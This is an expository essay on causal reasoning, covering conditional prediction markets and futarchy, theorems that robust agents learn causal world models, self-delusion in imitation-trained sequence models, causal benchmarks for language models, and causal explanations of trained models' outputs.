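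If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would hold a market before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. In the random-closing version, traders would bet on flipping coin A now, flipping coin B now, or waiting. No information could arrive between the trading and the choice, so coin A would trade at 60 cents and coin B at 59. If waiting guaranteed that the reveal would come before the flip, it would be worth 84 cents and would correctly have the highest price.

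Decision-makers who know more than traders create the same problem. Suppose traders expect a company's shares to be worth $105 if the board fires the chief executive, and either $80 or $120, with equal probability, if it keeps her. Given what the traders know, firing her is better by $5 on average. But if the board knows which figure is right, it will keep her only if the shares would be worth $120. Contracts conditional on keeping her will therefore trade at $120, which makes keeping her look better than firing her.

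Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* discusses a similar example and recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision clearly, and paying more for information shortly beforehand. But refunds weaken insiders' incentives. Suppose the company will follow the prices, and a director knows that the shares would be worth $80 if the chief executive stayed. He could sell "keep" contracts at $120 and hope to make $40 on each. But if his sales push the price below $105, the company will fire her and his trades will be refunded, so he will make nothing.

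An expert may even profit by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her for improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses. If she is honest, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she pretends that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and she can expect a reward for correcting the solar forecast. No information arrives between the final price and the decision, so better timing would not solve this problem.

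Alexander suggests another way to use timing, in which traders bet today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, so the expected prices are 6.25% for the challenger and 3.25% for the ruling party, which gives the correct difference of 3 points. For Bailey's coins, the same method would give 60 and 59 cents. Alexander concedes that information still hidden on the eve of the vote could distort the prices. The method also requires an accurate price for the option that is about to lose, but traders expect refunds on it, so they have little reason to correct mistakes.

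### The bronze bull

In these examples, information about something outside the market, such as oil or a trick coin, distorts prices. A later argument against Hanson is that traders' beliefs about the decision can themselves create the correlation.

Suppose someone proposes to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and that it would do slightly more harm than good. Traders believe that the market will approve the bull only if the economy is strong. Contracts that pay only if the bull is approved are then a bet on a strong economy, so they trade at a higher price, and the market approves the bull. The same reasoning could lead a market to reject a useful bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

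To put numbers on this, suppose that national welfare will be 110 in good times and 90 in bad times, that these are equally likely, and that the bull lowers welfare by 1. Let a be the chance of approval in good times and 1 − a the chance in bad times. Then

Price with the bull − price without it = (2a − 1) · (110 − 90) − 1

If a is 0.9, the prices are 107 and 92, a gap of 15 in favour of a harmful project. The bull is approved whenever a is above 0.525.

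This argument is weak because it assumes a value for a. If everyone already knows how the economy is doing, approval reveals nothing about it, and the gap shrinks to the true effect of −1. So the argument works only if private information is scattered among traders. Even then, once traders are sure that the bull will go ahead, approval is no longer a sign of good times, and the price with the bull should fall to 99. The bull can still go ahead if the price without it stays at 92, even though welfare without it would average 100. A trader who buys a few contracts at 92 will only get her money back, because the bull will still go ahead. To profit, she has to buy enough to push the price above 99 and stop the bull.

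A commenter on Dynomight's post defends futarchy by arguing that a trader whose own bid moves an option into the lead can't count on a refund, so she should make that bid only if she thinks the option is better. This protects a market only if someone has enough money and confidence to make such a bid.

### Deciding at random

An obvious remedy is to make some decisions at random, because randomisation removes every causal arrow into a decision, as it does in a medical trial. How well this works depends largely on which bets then count.

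Suppose all bets on the chosen option count, and officials let a coin flip settle a fraction ε of decisions. The chance of approving the bull in good times changes from a to

(1 − ε) · a + ε/2

and 2a − 1 shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε. With a at 0.9 and ε at 5%, the gap between the prices falls only from 15 to 14.2. Officials would have to make about 94% of their decisions at random before the market rejected the bull.

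Hanson suggests a more limited version, in which officials randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have accepted. In the example, this raises the price without the bull only from 92 to 92.8, because most rejections still come in bad times. A commenter on his post asks whether bets on rejection should count only if the rejection was random. That would work much better, because random rejections come from the same pool as approvals. Contracts for them would trade at 108, against 107 for approvals, correctly showing that the bull lowers the outcome by 1.

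Dynomight's 2022 post describes a more general solution. Officials roll a 20-sided die. On a 20, a coin flip decides which option is chosen, and bets on that option count. On any other number, everyone gets a refund and officials decide however they like, including by following the prices. Traders can make or lose money only when the choice is random, so the prices are estimates of E[Y|do(choose)], which is 99 with the bull and 100 without it.

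Making some decisions at random means that officials will take the worse of two options 2.5% of the time, even if the prices identify it correctly. That may be acceptable for a decision about a bronze bull, but Dynomight hopes that NATO would not declare a no-fly zone at random. Randomizing also makes it harder to attract traders. If a contract costs 50 cents and is worth 60, a buyer can expect a 20% profit if her bet counts. But it counts only 2.5% of the time, so her expected return is 0.5%, and she could do better with a savings account.

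Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how to compensate for this. If s is the usual reward for a forecast and d is the chance that officials choose the option it concerns, the market pays

s/d

A forecast about an option with a 1% chance of being chosen therefore earns 100 times the usual reward if officials choose that option. The larger payment offsets the smaller chance of being paid, so the expert in the solar and wind example would no longer gain by lying about wind. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the only best policy for each forecast only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. This result covers experts who consider one forecast at a time, since someone who trades repeatedly might still profit later by misleading others. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the organiser's largest possible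 payment grows without limit.

Supporters of random decisions think insurance could cover these rare but large payments. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory) proposes deciding at random only 0.1% of the time. For a fee of a little over $10,000, a company that took on many such markets could provide $10 million in the rare case where bets count. Critics in the comments reply that traders would still have to tie up their own money and would want extra compensation for such unlikely payouts.

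Manipulation could also be cheap. Suppose officials choosing between two contractors decide at random 1% of the time, and otherwise choose the one whose bets have the higher market price 80% of the time. The worse contractor can buy bets on itself to keep their price up. It then wins the job about 79% of the time through its effect on the price, but its stake is at risk only in the 0.5% of cases where a coin flip selects it. It could therefore afford to stake about 158 times its profit from the job. Other traders could bet against it, but their bets would count just as rarely, so they would need to be able to make very large bets without setting aside the full amount.

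### How often the bias would matter

Hanson and Dynomight agree that conditional prices can differ from causal effects, and that conditioning on a random decision solves the problem. Their main disagreement is practical. Hanson thinks organisations can usually arrange for no relevant information to arrive between the price and the decision. Dynomight thinks conditional prices deserve the same scepticism as observational statistics, unless someone can specify conditions that guarantee they are causal. The bronze bull raises a theoretical question. Its supporters think the bias can persist even when the market makes the decision and nothing outside it interferes, but to show that, they would have to derive the correlation from traders' behaviour instead of assuming it.

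Hanson argues that the bias is rare because it reverses the ranking of options in only a few of the cases he draws. But how rare it is in practice depends on how often real decisions resemble those cases. The Manifold newsletter compares the coin experiment to gerrymandering, a real problem for elections that doesn't make representative government unworkable. It points out that the experiment needed known odds, a scheduled reveal and a market that settled itself. But traders don't need to know the exact odds, because a trader will pay more for any option she expects to be cancelled if it turns out to be bad.

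A later test on Manifold went better for futarchy. Traders played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles committed to a move before each round's markets opened and could then bet in them until 12 hours before the round ended. The traders played whichever move had the highest conditional price. They won 4–3, but someone choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

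## Whether a system trained to predict can learn causes

Traders in a conditional market have to forecast what would follow from a decision, and a trained model could make such forecasts too. This suggests an objection to the contrast between predictive and causal models. To predict correctly what would happen if the health service gave everyone the herbal tonic, a model would have to contain information about whether the tonic works. A good enough predictor would therefore also be a causal model, and training it to predict might be enough.

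The objection is right about what such a model must contain. But a model can predict the existing tonic records perfectly without that information, because four causal models with different implications produce the same records. Whether a model needs the information therefore depends on what it has to predict well.

### Doing well when the world changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of the objector's claim. In the paper's setup, an agent observes some features of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected payoff and the highest expected payoff it could have achieved. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well without practising under the new conditions.

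The theorem covers *local interventions*, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others. Examples are fixing the variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or swapping "yes" and "no". The theorem also covers mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

If the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, including those it never observes. If the agent has a little regret, its choices determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak edges and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model contains everything needed to choose well after such changes.

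The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the variables behind the payoff. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, it also allows for rare exceptions, which have measure zero. In one such exception, a variable changes only the spread of the payoff, not its average, so the best decision stays the same.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a random person will be healthy at the end of the year. A correct bet on health pays $9, a correct bet on illness pays $1, and a wrong bet pays nothing. If the chance of health is h, betting on health is better when 9h > 1 − h, that is, when h is above 10%.

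Now tell the agent that everyone will get the tonic with probability q, and that otherwise an epidemic will leave everyone ill. The chance of health is q · P(Y=1|do(X=1)), so an agent without regret switches to betting on health at

q = 0.1 / P(Y=1|do(X=1))

If everybody gets the tonic, the switch point is 0.125 if the tonic works, 0.2 if it does nothing and 0.25 if it does harm. If nobody gets it, the three switch points are 0.5, 0.2 and about 0.17. Anyone who can ask the agent about enough bets can find its switch points and calculate the tonic's effect from them. In a larger graph, the questioner starts with the direct causes of the payoff and works backwards, one variable at a time.

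An agent trained only on the tonic records cannot tell which switch points are right. Richens and Everitt make the same point about classifiers, which learn to predict labels Y from features X. A classifier that has to handle interventions on both X and Y implicitly has to solve a causal discovery problem. The original data usually aren't enough to solve it, but data from the changed environment may be. For example, if someone intervenes on Y and the distribution of X changes, then Y affects X.

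A system can therefore be "good enough" at predicting more cases from the same source without causal knowledge, but it needs causal knowledge to choose well after interventions. The theorem shows what an agent must have learned if it can make those choices well, but not that any particular training will produce such an agent.

### Achieving many goals in one world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent moves between states by taking actions, and its goals can have several parts, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a broken machine. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine the probability P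 that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that require the agent to commit to a prediction about its environment. For example, a robot might have to push a door 50 times, where the door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. Before it starts pushing, the robot's first move commits it to one of two outcomes, that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. A perfect robot chooses "more than k" when k is below 15 and "at most k" once k reaches 15, so the point where it switches shows that the door opens on about 15/50 of pushes.

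These goals have a depth of 101. With δ at 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 7 percentage points. With 5,000 pushes, the maximum would be 0.7 points. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Agents that care only about the next state are an exception, because they can choose perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

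Achieving many goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to interventions. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan together. To use the switch well, a robot must know what pressing it does, but not whether the fan gets its power through the lamp. The wiring matters only when someone removes the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

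Later work relaxes several of the theorems' assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, as a factory robot's do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings.

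*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that good average performance is enough to recover the probabilities. But these describe the effects of actions only if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, they don't determine counterfactuals, such as where a different action would have led on a particular occasion.

### A causal model that nobody wrote down

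The online essay *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* criticises the 2024 theorem for assuming that the agent is told about each intervention, when real agents have to notice changes through their senses. In the comments, one of the theorem's authors replies that adapting without being told is harder, so an agent that manages it must know at least as much as one that is told. This is a good answer for agents that succeed, but it also suggests that few real agents will meet the theorem's conditions.

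*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) raises a related objection to the 2025 theorem, that it relies on goals that seem unnatural. For example, people rarely ask a robot to bet on how often a door will open.

The essay also criticises the term "world model" for suggesting a distinct part of the agent that represents the world, whereas the theorem is only about behaviour. The questioner chooses the variables, so someone could recover one graph by asking an agent about salt and blood pressure and another by asking it about diet and life expectancy, and neither graph has to exist inside the agent. Richens and colleagues also say that their result doesn't show that an agent uses a world model to plan.

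A result about behaviour is enough to support the claim that decisions need causal knowledge. An experienced nurse may respond well to many kinds of change without being able to draw a causal graph, and a neural network may do so through millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. If their choices are good across enough interventions, those choices contain the same information as a causal graph, so the nurse and the network must have acquired that information.

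### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

A model can also predict an expert's behaviour perfectly and still go wrong as soon as it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens in *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do with text. One way to build an agent is to train such a model on recordings of an expert and let it take the actions it predicts the expert would take.

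But the expert may have known things the recordings leave out. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize, so the recordings show a prize in every opened box. A model without information about where the prize is will pick a box at random and then predict with certainty that it contains the prize, when the real chance is 1/2.

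The error can build up over several actions. Suppose half of a clinic's feverish patients have a bacterial infection and half have a viral one. A doctor who has seen the lab result prescribes an antibiotic on 90% of days if the infection is bacterial and on 10% if it is viral. A model learns from her prescriptions and then replaces her, but it never sees the lab results. On the first day it prescribes an antibiotic with probability 1/2. If it does, and treats this prescription as if the doctor had written it, then

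P(bacterial|antibiotic) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

On the second day, the model will therefore prescribe an antibiotic with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it prescribes one, the probability it assigns to a bacterial infection rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, although nobody has examined the patient. The model can make this mistake without a separate variable for the infection, because its predictions about later prescriptions change in the same way.

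Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything else it receives as ordinary evidence. An intervention removes the arrow from the infection to the prescription, so P(bacterial|do(antibiotic)) stays at 0.5. The model can still learn from what happens next. Suppose after a day on the antibiotic, the fever falls in 80% of bacterial cases and 40% of viral ones.

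| Probability of a bacterial infection | If the fever falls | If the fever persists |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription treated as evidence | 95% | 75% |
| Prescription treated as an intervention | 67% | 25% |

If the fever persists, the model that treats its prescription as evidence will prescribe the antibiotic again with probability 70%, and the corrected model with probability 30%. Ortega and colleagues note that under broad conditions, a model corrected in this way comes to act as the expert would, because it gradually learns from the results of its actions what the expert knew.

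The remedy requires knowing the causal graph. Leaving the probability at 0.5 is right because the infection came before the prescription. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the model's choice would be evidence of the prize's location. The delusion also doesn't arise if the model sees everything the expert saw, because once the lab result is known, the prescription adds no information about the infection.

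A model of how an environment responds to actions can have the same problem. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) shows that if hidden factors influence both the actions in the data and their outcomes, such a model can predict the data accurately and still be wrong about the actions' effects.

### Testing language models

In 2023, sceptics argued that language models were "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text but can't work out anything new about causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes one version of the argument, that these models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data".

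Testing whether a predictive model can learn causes requires questions it can't answer from memory. Asking whether smoking causes cancer tests only recall. *METER* (2026), a benchmark of 4,145 items, covers causal relations described in a passage, so it also tests reading and applying the passage. Neither kind of question requires a model to discover causes in an unfamiliar system.

*CLadder*, a widely used benchmark from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions from random causal graphs and probabilities. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question includes the graph and the numbers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can calculate an answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports original scores of 52% for GPT-3.5 and 62% for GPT-4. Guessing would get about half the questions right.

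Recent models regularly score above 90%, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this reflects causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, on surface features of the questions, and it got 87% right. Many questions state P(X=1|Y=0) and P(X=1|Y=1) and ask whether do(Y=1) would make X more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the expected answer. With the earlier blood-pressure records, using the same shortcut would mean giving everyone a drug that lowers the survival rate.

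Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. The answers should then have been impossible to derive, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A high CLadder score therefore isn't good evidence of causal reasoning, although the models may be capable of it even if they didn't need it for these questions. Models with high CLadder scores also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with a similar design, which is more direct evidence of a weakness in causal reasoning.

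Models do better at some practical tasks. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in AI agents that analyse data, and reports pass rates of 96% for GPT-6 and 81% for the older GPT-5.5.

Deciding what data to collect is harder for a model. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated systems whose variables had random names, so that remembered facts would not help. The models could pay to observe cases or run experiments, and had to find the direct causes of an outcome and the size of each effect.

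In one part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, received a ready-made set of experiments. When each experiment changed one variable and held the other candidate causes fixed, the model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the other variables could respond to the change, it did so in only 9.

The difference matters because an indirect cause can look like a direct one. Suppose raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises the outcome by 3. If B can respond, raising A by 1 raises the outcome by 6, even though A has no direct effect on the outcome. Holding B fixed shows this, because raising A then leaves the outcome unchanged.

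The models rarely ran controlled experiments on their own. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to models drawing conclusions before collecting enough evidence. Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, but even then the models ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. Three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted did run them with a five-step procedure, but they still did worse than stronger models.

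*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in a simulated laboratory. An agent experiments on one crystal, then must predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same hidden laws. The test scores the prediction separately from the causal model the agent recovers, because an agent can predict the frequency correctly without finding the mechanism. Many agents stopped experimenting too early, and having them check their conclusions for consistency helped.

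The strong form of the parrot argument doesn't fit these results, because a model can't identify 14 of 15 sets of causes among variables with meaningless names by reciting. But the same model does much worse when the evidence is less well chosen, so a good answer may depend on the skill of whoever designed the experiments.

### What different training data can supply

More records like those of the tonic purchases can't supply the missing edges without an added assumption, such as faithfulness. But language models learn from text that includes reports of drug trials, repair manuals, and people's explanations of why something went wrong. A model trained only to predict this text can learn that a trial found the tonic useless, and can use that fact to advise the health service. It can learn this from passive training because somebody else ran the trial. A model can learn causal edges that people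 have already found in this way, but it can also learn their mistakes.

Recordings of experiments can also teach a system how to find new causal links. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert in simulated systems with five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. D never affected E in the training recordings, even indirectly, but it was part of the strongest influence on E in the tests. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to strategies based on correlations.

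The agent had to intervene in each new system, not just watch it. The recordings also had to show the results of the expert's experiments. The doctor's prescriptions were interventions too, but she based them on lab results that the model never received. The clinic's records can't show what antibiotics do unless someone adds the missing results or makes an assumption in their place.

A system can learn from its own actions how the things it can change affect the things it can observe. If the model at the clinic prescribed the antibiotic at random to enough patients and recorded their temperatures, it would learn the drug's average effect on fever, provided it didn't treat its prescriptions as evidence about the infection. But it wouldn't learn the causes of anything it can't influence, such as why some patients caught a bacterial infection.

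## What changing an input shows about the model itself

The clinic's model could learn what an antibiotic does by prescribing it and recording the results, but it can't control most of what affects a patient. An analyst examining a trained model can set every input. She can also run the same case twice with only one number changed, which nobody can do with a patient. Changing inputs is therefore close to an ideal experiment for questions about the model's own computation.

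### The trained model as a mechanism

A trained model computes a number from its inputs by fixed steps, so it is a mechanism. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a causal model with an arrow to the output from each input the function uses. In ordinary use, facts about a person determine the inputs. An analyst who sets an input to a value she chooses cuts the arrow from the person to that input and leaves the function unchanged, which is an intervention in the full sense of do(X=x). *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) relies on the same idea to argue that attribution methods should use interventional probabilities.

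When the analyst alone decides what a model's input is, no confounder can link that input to the output, so the usual obstacles to causal inference are absent. She can also find counterfactual outputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual output as the one a model would have produced under an intervention, with all other external factors held fixed. A trial could not show whether a particular patient would have survived without treatment, because the trait U was hidden. A deterministic model has no hidden U, so the analyst can run it again with the changed input. If the model draws random numbers, as language models often do when choosing words, she has to keep those the same too.

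When the teacher changes the grade input from 75 to 85, the change causes the model's estimate to rise from 10.8 hours to 12.4. She can know this without assuming anything about students. Tull and colleagues point out that causal inference is easy in this case because every variable is observable and every experiment is possible.

### Three claims about one changed output

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, gives a typical explanation of this kind. A model predicts that a patient will have a stroke, and it would have predicted no stroke if her body mass index (BMI) had been 27 instead of 33. A listener could take this to mean any of three things:

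1. The output depends on this model input.
2. The outcome depends on this feature in the world, so BMI affects strokes.
3. The output would change if the person's feature changed, so the model would predict no stroke if she were thinner.

Changing one input while holding the others fixed shows only how the model's output depends on that input. It doesn't show how the prediction would change if the person herself changed, because she can't usually lose weight and leave everything else in her file as it was. Suppose a simple model adds a woman's BMI to half the amount by which her blood pressure exceeds 120, and predicts a stroke if the total is above 40. With a BMI of 33 and a blood pressure of 150, she scores 33 + 15 = 48. Changing only the BMI entry to 27 lowers the score to 42, so the model still predicts a stroke. If she actually loses the weight and her blood pressure falls to 140, she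 scores 27 + 10 = 37, and the model no longer predicts one.

Each claim can be true or false for its own reasons, as three small models show.

| Model and feature | Output depends on the input | Outcome depends on the feature | Output would change with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study time, estimated from the grade | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strokes, predicted from blood pressure while ignoring the weight input | No | Yes | Yes |
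| Thermometer faults, predicted when two readings differ | Yes | No | No |

If weight affects strokes by raising blood pressure, a patient who loses weight will get a lower prediction from the second model because her pressure falls, even though changing only the weight input doesn't change the prediction. In the third model, the feature is the temperature of a freezer with two thermometers in it. Changing one reading by hand sets off the alarm, but warming the freezer doesn't, because both readings rise together.

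*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the term *model intervention effect* for the difference in a model's output when one feature changes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. It warns that this effect does not in general show that the feature causes the real-world outcome. The effect does show this under certain conditions on the features, but further perturbation cannot establish that those conditions hold.

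Even when a model is accurate, attribution scores for its inputs do not show what would happen if someone changed one of those inputs in real life. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that correctly gives a woman a 15% chance of a stroke within five years. An attribution method assigns +0.2 to her profession, +0.2 to her exercise habits, −0.1 to her BMI and −0.3 to her age. She would be foolish to change jobs because of these scores, since a new job might also alter her exercise habits, and the link between profession and strokes might be spurious.

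### The model or the phenomenon

Freiesleben sorts explanations by whether they explain the model or the phenomenon it models, and by whether they are associative or causal. For strokes, the four combinations suit different people.

| Target and kind | Question | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model, associative | How do predictions vary with BMI? | A doctor who disagrees with a prediction |
| Model, causal | What does changing the BMI input do to the prediction? | An insurer worried that customers could game the model |
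| Phenomenon, associative | How does the risk of a stroke vary with BMI? | A scientist looking for new predictors |
| Phenomenon, causal | What would losing weight do to the risk? | A patient who wants to lower it |

The insurer can answer its question by changing the model's inputs. Freiesleben warns that a good answer to one question may not answer another at all, which is worse than a poor answer to the right question.

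The doctor's place in the table is debatable, because she wants to know what the model based its prediction on, and an association could mislead her. The model that ignores weight still gives heavier patients higher predictions on average, because they tend to have higher blood pressure. The claim that the output would change if the person's feature changed doesn't fit neatly into any row. It is about the model's output, but changing one feature of a person can also change their other features, so testing the claim requires both the model's function and a causal graph of the features.

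### When either of two inputs is enough

Knowing what happens when each input is changed alone is not always enough to explain an output. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) describes a lender's model that approves applicants with a credit score over 700 and more than $3,000 in the bank. The model rejects an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. Raising the balance above $3,000 reverses the decision, so in this case the balance explains it.

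Now take an applicant with a score of 650 and a balance of $2,500. Let A mean that the score is too low and B that the balance is too low. The model rejects anyone for whom A or B is true:

| | Balance too low | Balance high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | Reject | Reject |
| Score high enough | Reject | Approve |

This applicant is in the top left cell, where changing either input alone makes no difference. A test that varies one input at a time gives her score and her balance zero importance, the same as an input the model does not use. The legal *but-for* test has the same weakness, since it counts something as a cause only if the result would not have happened without it.

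The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause* to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions. In each, a set of facts is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the output both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would change the output, possibly while certain other variables are held fixed.
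3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ in the values at which an analyst may hold the other variables. The two earlier versions allow values that the variables did not actually have, as long as the original facts would still be enough to produce the output. An analyst may therefore suppose that the balance was high enough. The output then depends on the score, so the low score is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the low balance. *Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, likewise counts each of two arsonists as a cause when both drop a match and one match would burn down the forest.

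Halpern's later version lets the analyst hold variables only at their actual values. Raising only the score or only the balance would still lead to rejection, so neither the low score nor the low balance is a cause by itself. Changing both leads to approval, so the pair is a cause and each fact is part of it. Halpern considers it an advantage that this version distinguishes a lender that rejects people for failing either condition from one that rejects only people who fail both. With the second lender, each failure would be a cause by itself.

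Biradar and colleagues turn the idea into a measure called *responsibility*. They count only minimal sets of inputs, meaning sets where changing all the inputs together can change the output but changing only some of them cannot. An input's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest minimal set that includes it, or 0 if no minimal set does. The second applicant's score and balance get 1/2 each, and the first applicant's balance gets 1. Minimal sets are hard to find because a model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to try. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, therefore compute approximate explanations from definitions of this kind, using only an image classifier's inputs and outputs.

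Changing inputs in combination is still not enough if the replacement values are badly chosen. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns "true" if X₁ − X₂ is greater than 1 and ignores X₃. When all three inputs are 1, the output is "false". Replacing any combination of them with 0 leaves it "false", so X₁ scores zero, the same as X₃, even though raising X₁ to 3 would make the output "true". The paper proposes looking among similar cases for those where changing an input is most likely to be both necessary and sufficient for a change in the output.

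People who ask why something happened often want to know both what was enough to bring it about and what would have prevented it. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) require an explanation to address both. They define it as a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output across the cases under consideration, and at least one of those values must belong to an actual cause. The applicant's rejection has two explanations, her score and her balance. A photograph's "cat" label may have several, such as the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Most tools report only one explanation, so highlighting the ears doesn't show that the tail was irrelevant.

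Whether part of an input is enough to explain an output also depends on which alternative inputs one considers. Brain tumours are rare, so a classifier will label nearly all scans from the general population "no tumour". Nearly all of them would keep that label if one pixel were fixed at its value in the scan being explained, so a single pixel almost qualifies as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring the fixed pixels to make the label nearly certain. An explanation then has to cover all the most likely tumour sites, which is closer to what a radiologist would offer.

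### Same outputs, different mechanism

Suppose the lender has two programs. One checks the credit score first, rejects the applicant immediately if it is too low, and checks the balance only if the score passes. The other checks the balance first. Both programs give the same decision for every possible applicant, so changing the inputs cannot show which program is in use. But if an applicant's score and balance are both too low, the first program rejects her because of her score and the second because of her balance.

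Halpern's definition gives this verdict once the steps appear as variables. For the program that checks the score first:

rejected at step 1 = score too low

rejected at step 2 = balance too low, and not rejected at step 1

rejected = rejected at step 1 or rejected at step 2

The applicant was not rejected at step 2. If we hold that fact fixed and raise her score, the program approves her, so the low score is an actual cause. No fact we can hold fixed makes the same argument work for her balance. Halpern's example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A description that mentions only the throws and the broken bottle doesn't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

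Sometimes it is unclear whether an input contributed at all. Another of Halpern's examples is a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The first is at 1, the others are at −1, and the lamp is on. If the lamp lights whenever at least two switches match, the first switch did not contribute. If it lights whenever at least one of the three positions has no switch in it, the first switch contributed by helping to leave position 0 empty. The two rules give the same result for all 27 arrangements of the switches, so changing the switches cannot show which rule the lamp follows.

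The same problem arises with a rule and a lookup table. Suppose a rule answers "yes" when at least six of ten conditions hold. A table with 1,024 stored answers, one for each combination of conditions, can give the same answers. Changing the table's input only selects a different entry. The rule answers "yes" because enough conditions hold, while the table does so because somebody stored "yes" in that entry. This difference matters for repairing or modifying the model, because lowering the rule's threshold to five changes 252 answers at once, while editing one table entry changes only one.

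### Intervening inside the model

An analyst can tell such mechanisms apart by intervening on the steps between input and output. In neural networks those steps are millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so researchers first try to extract meaningful pieces of information from them. They also call these pieces "features". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that the word, used this way, doesn't imply a corresponding property in the world, so "internal features" is a safer name.

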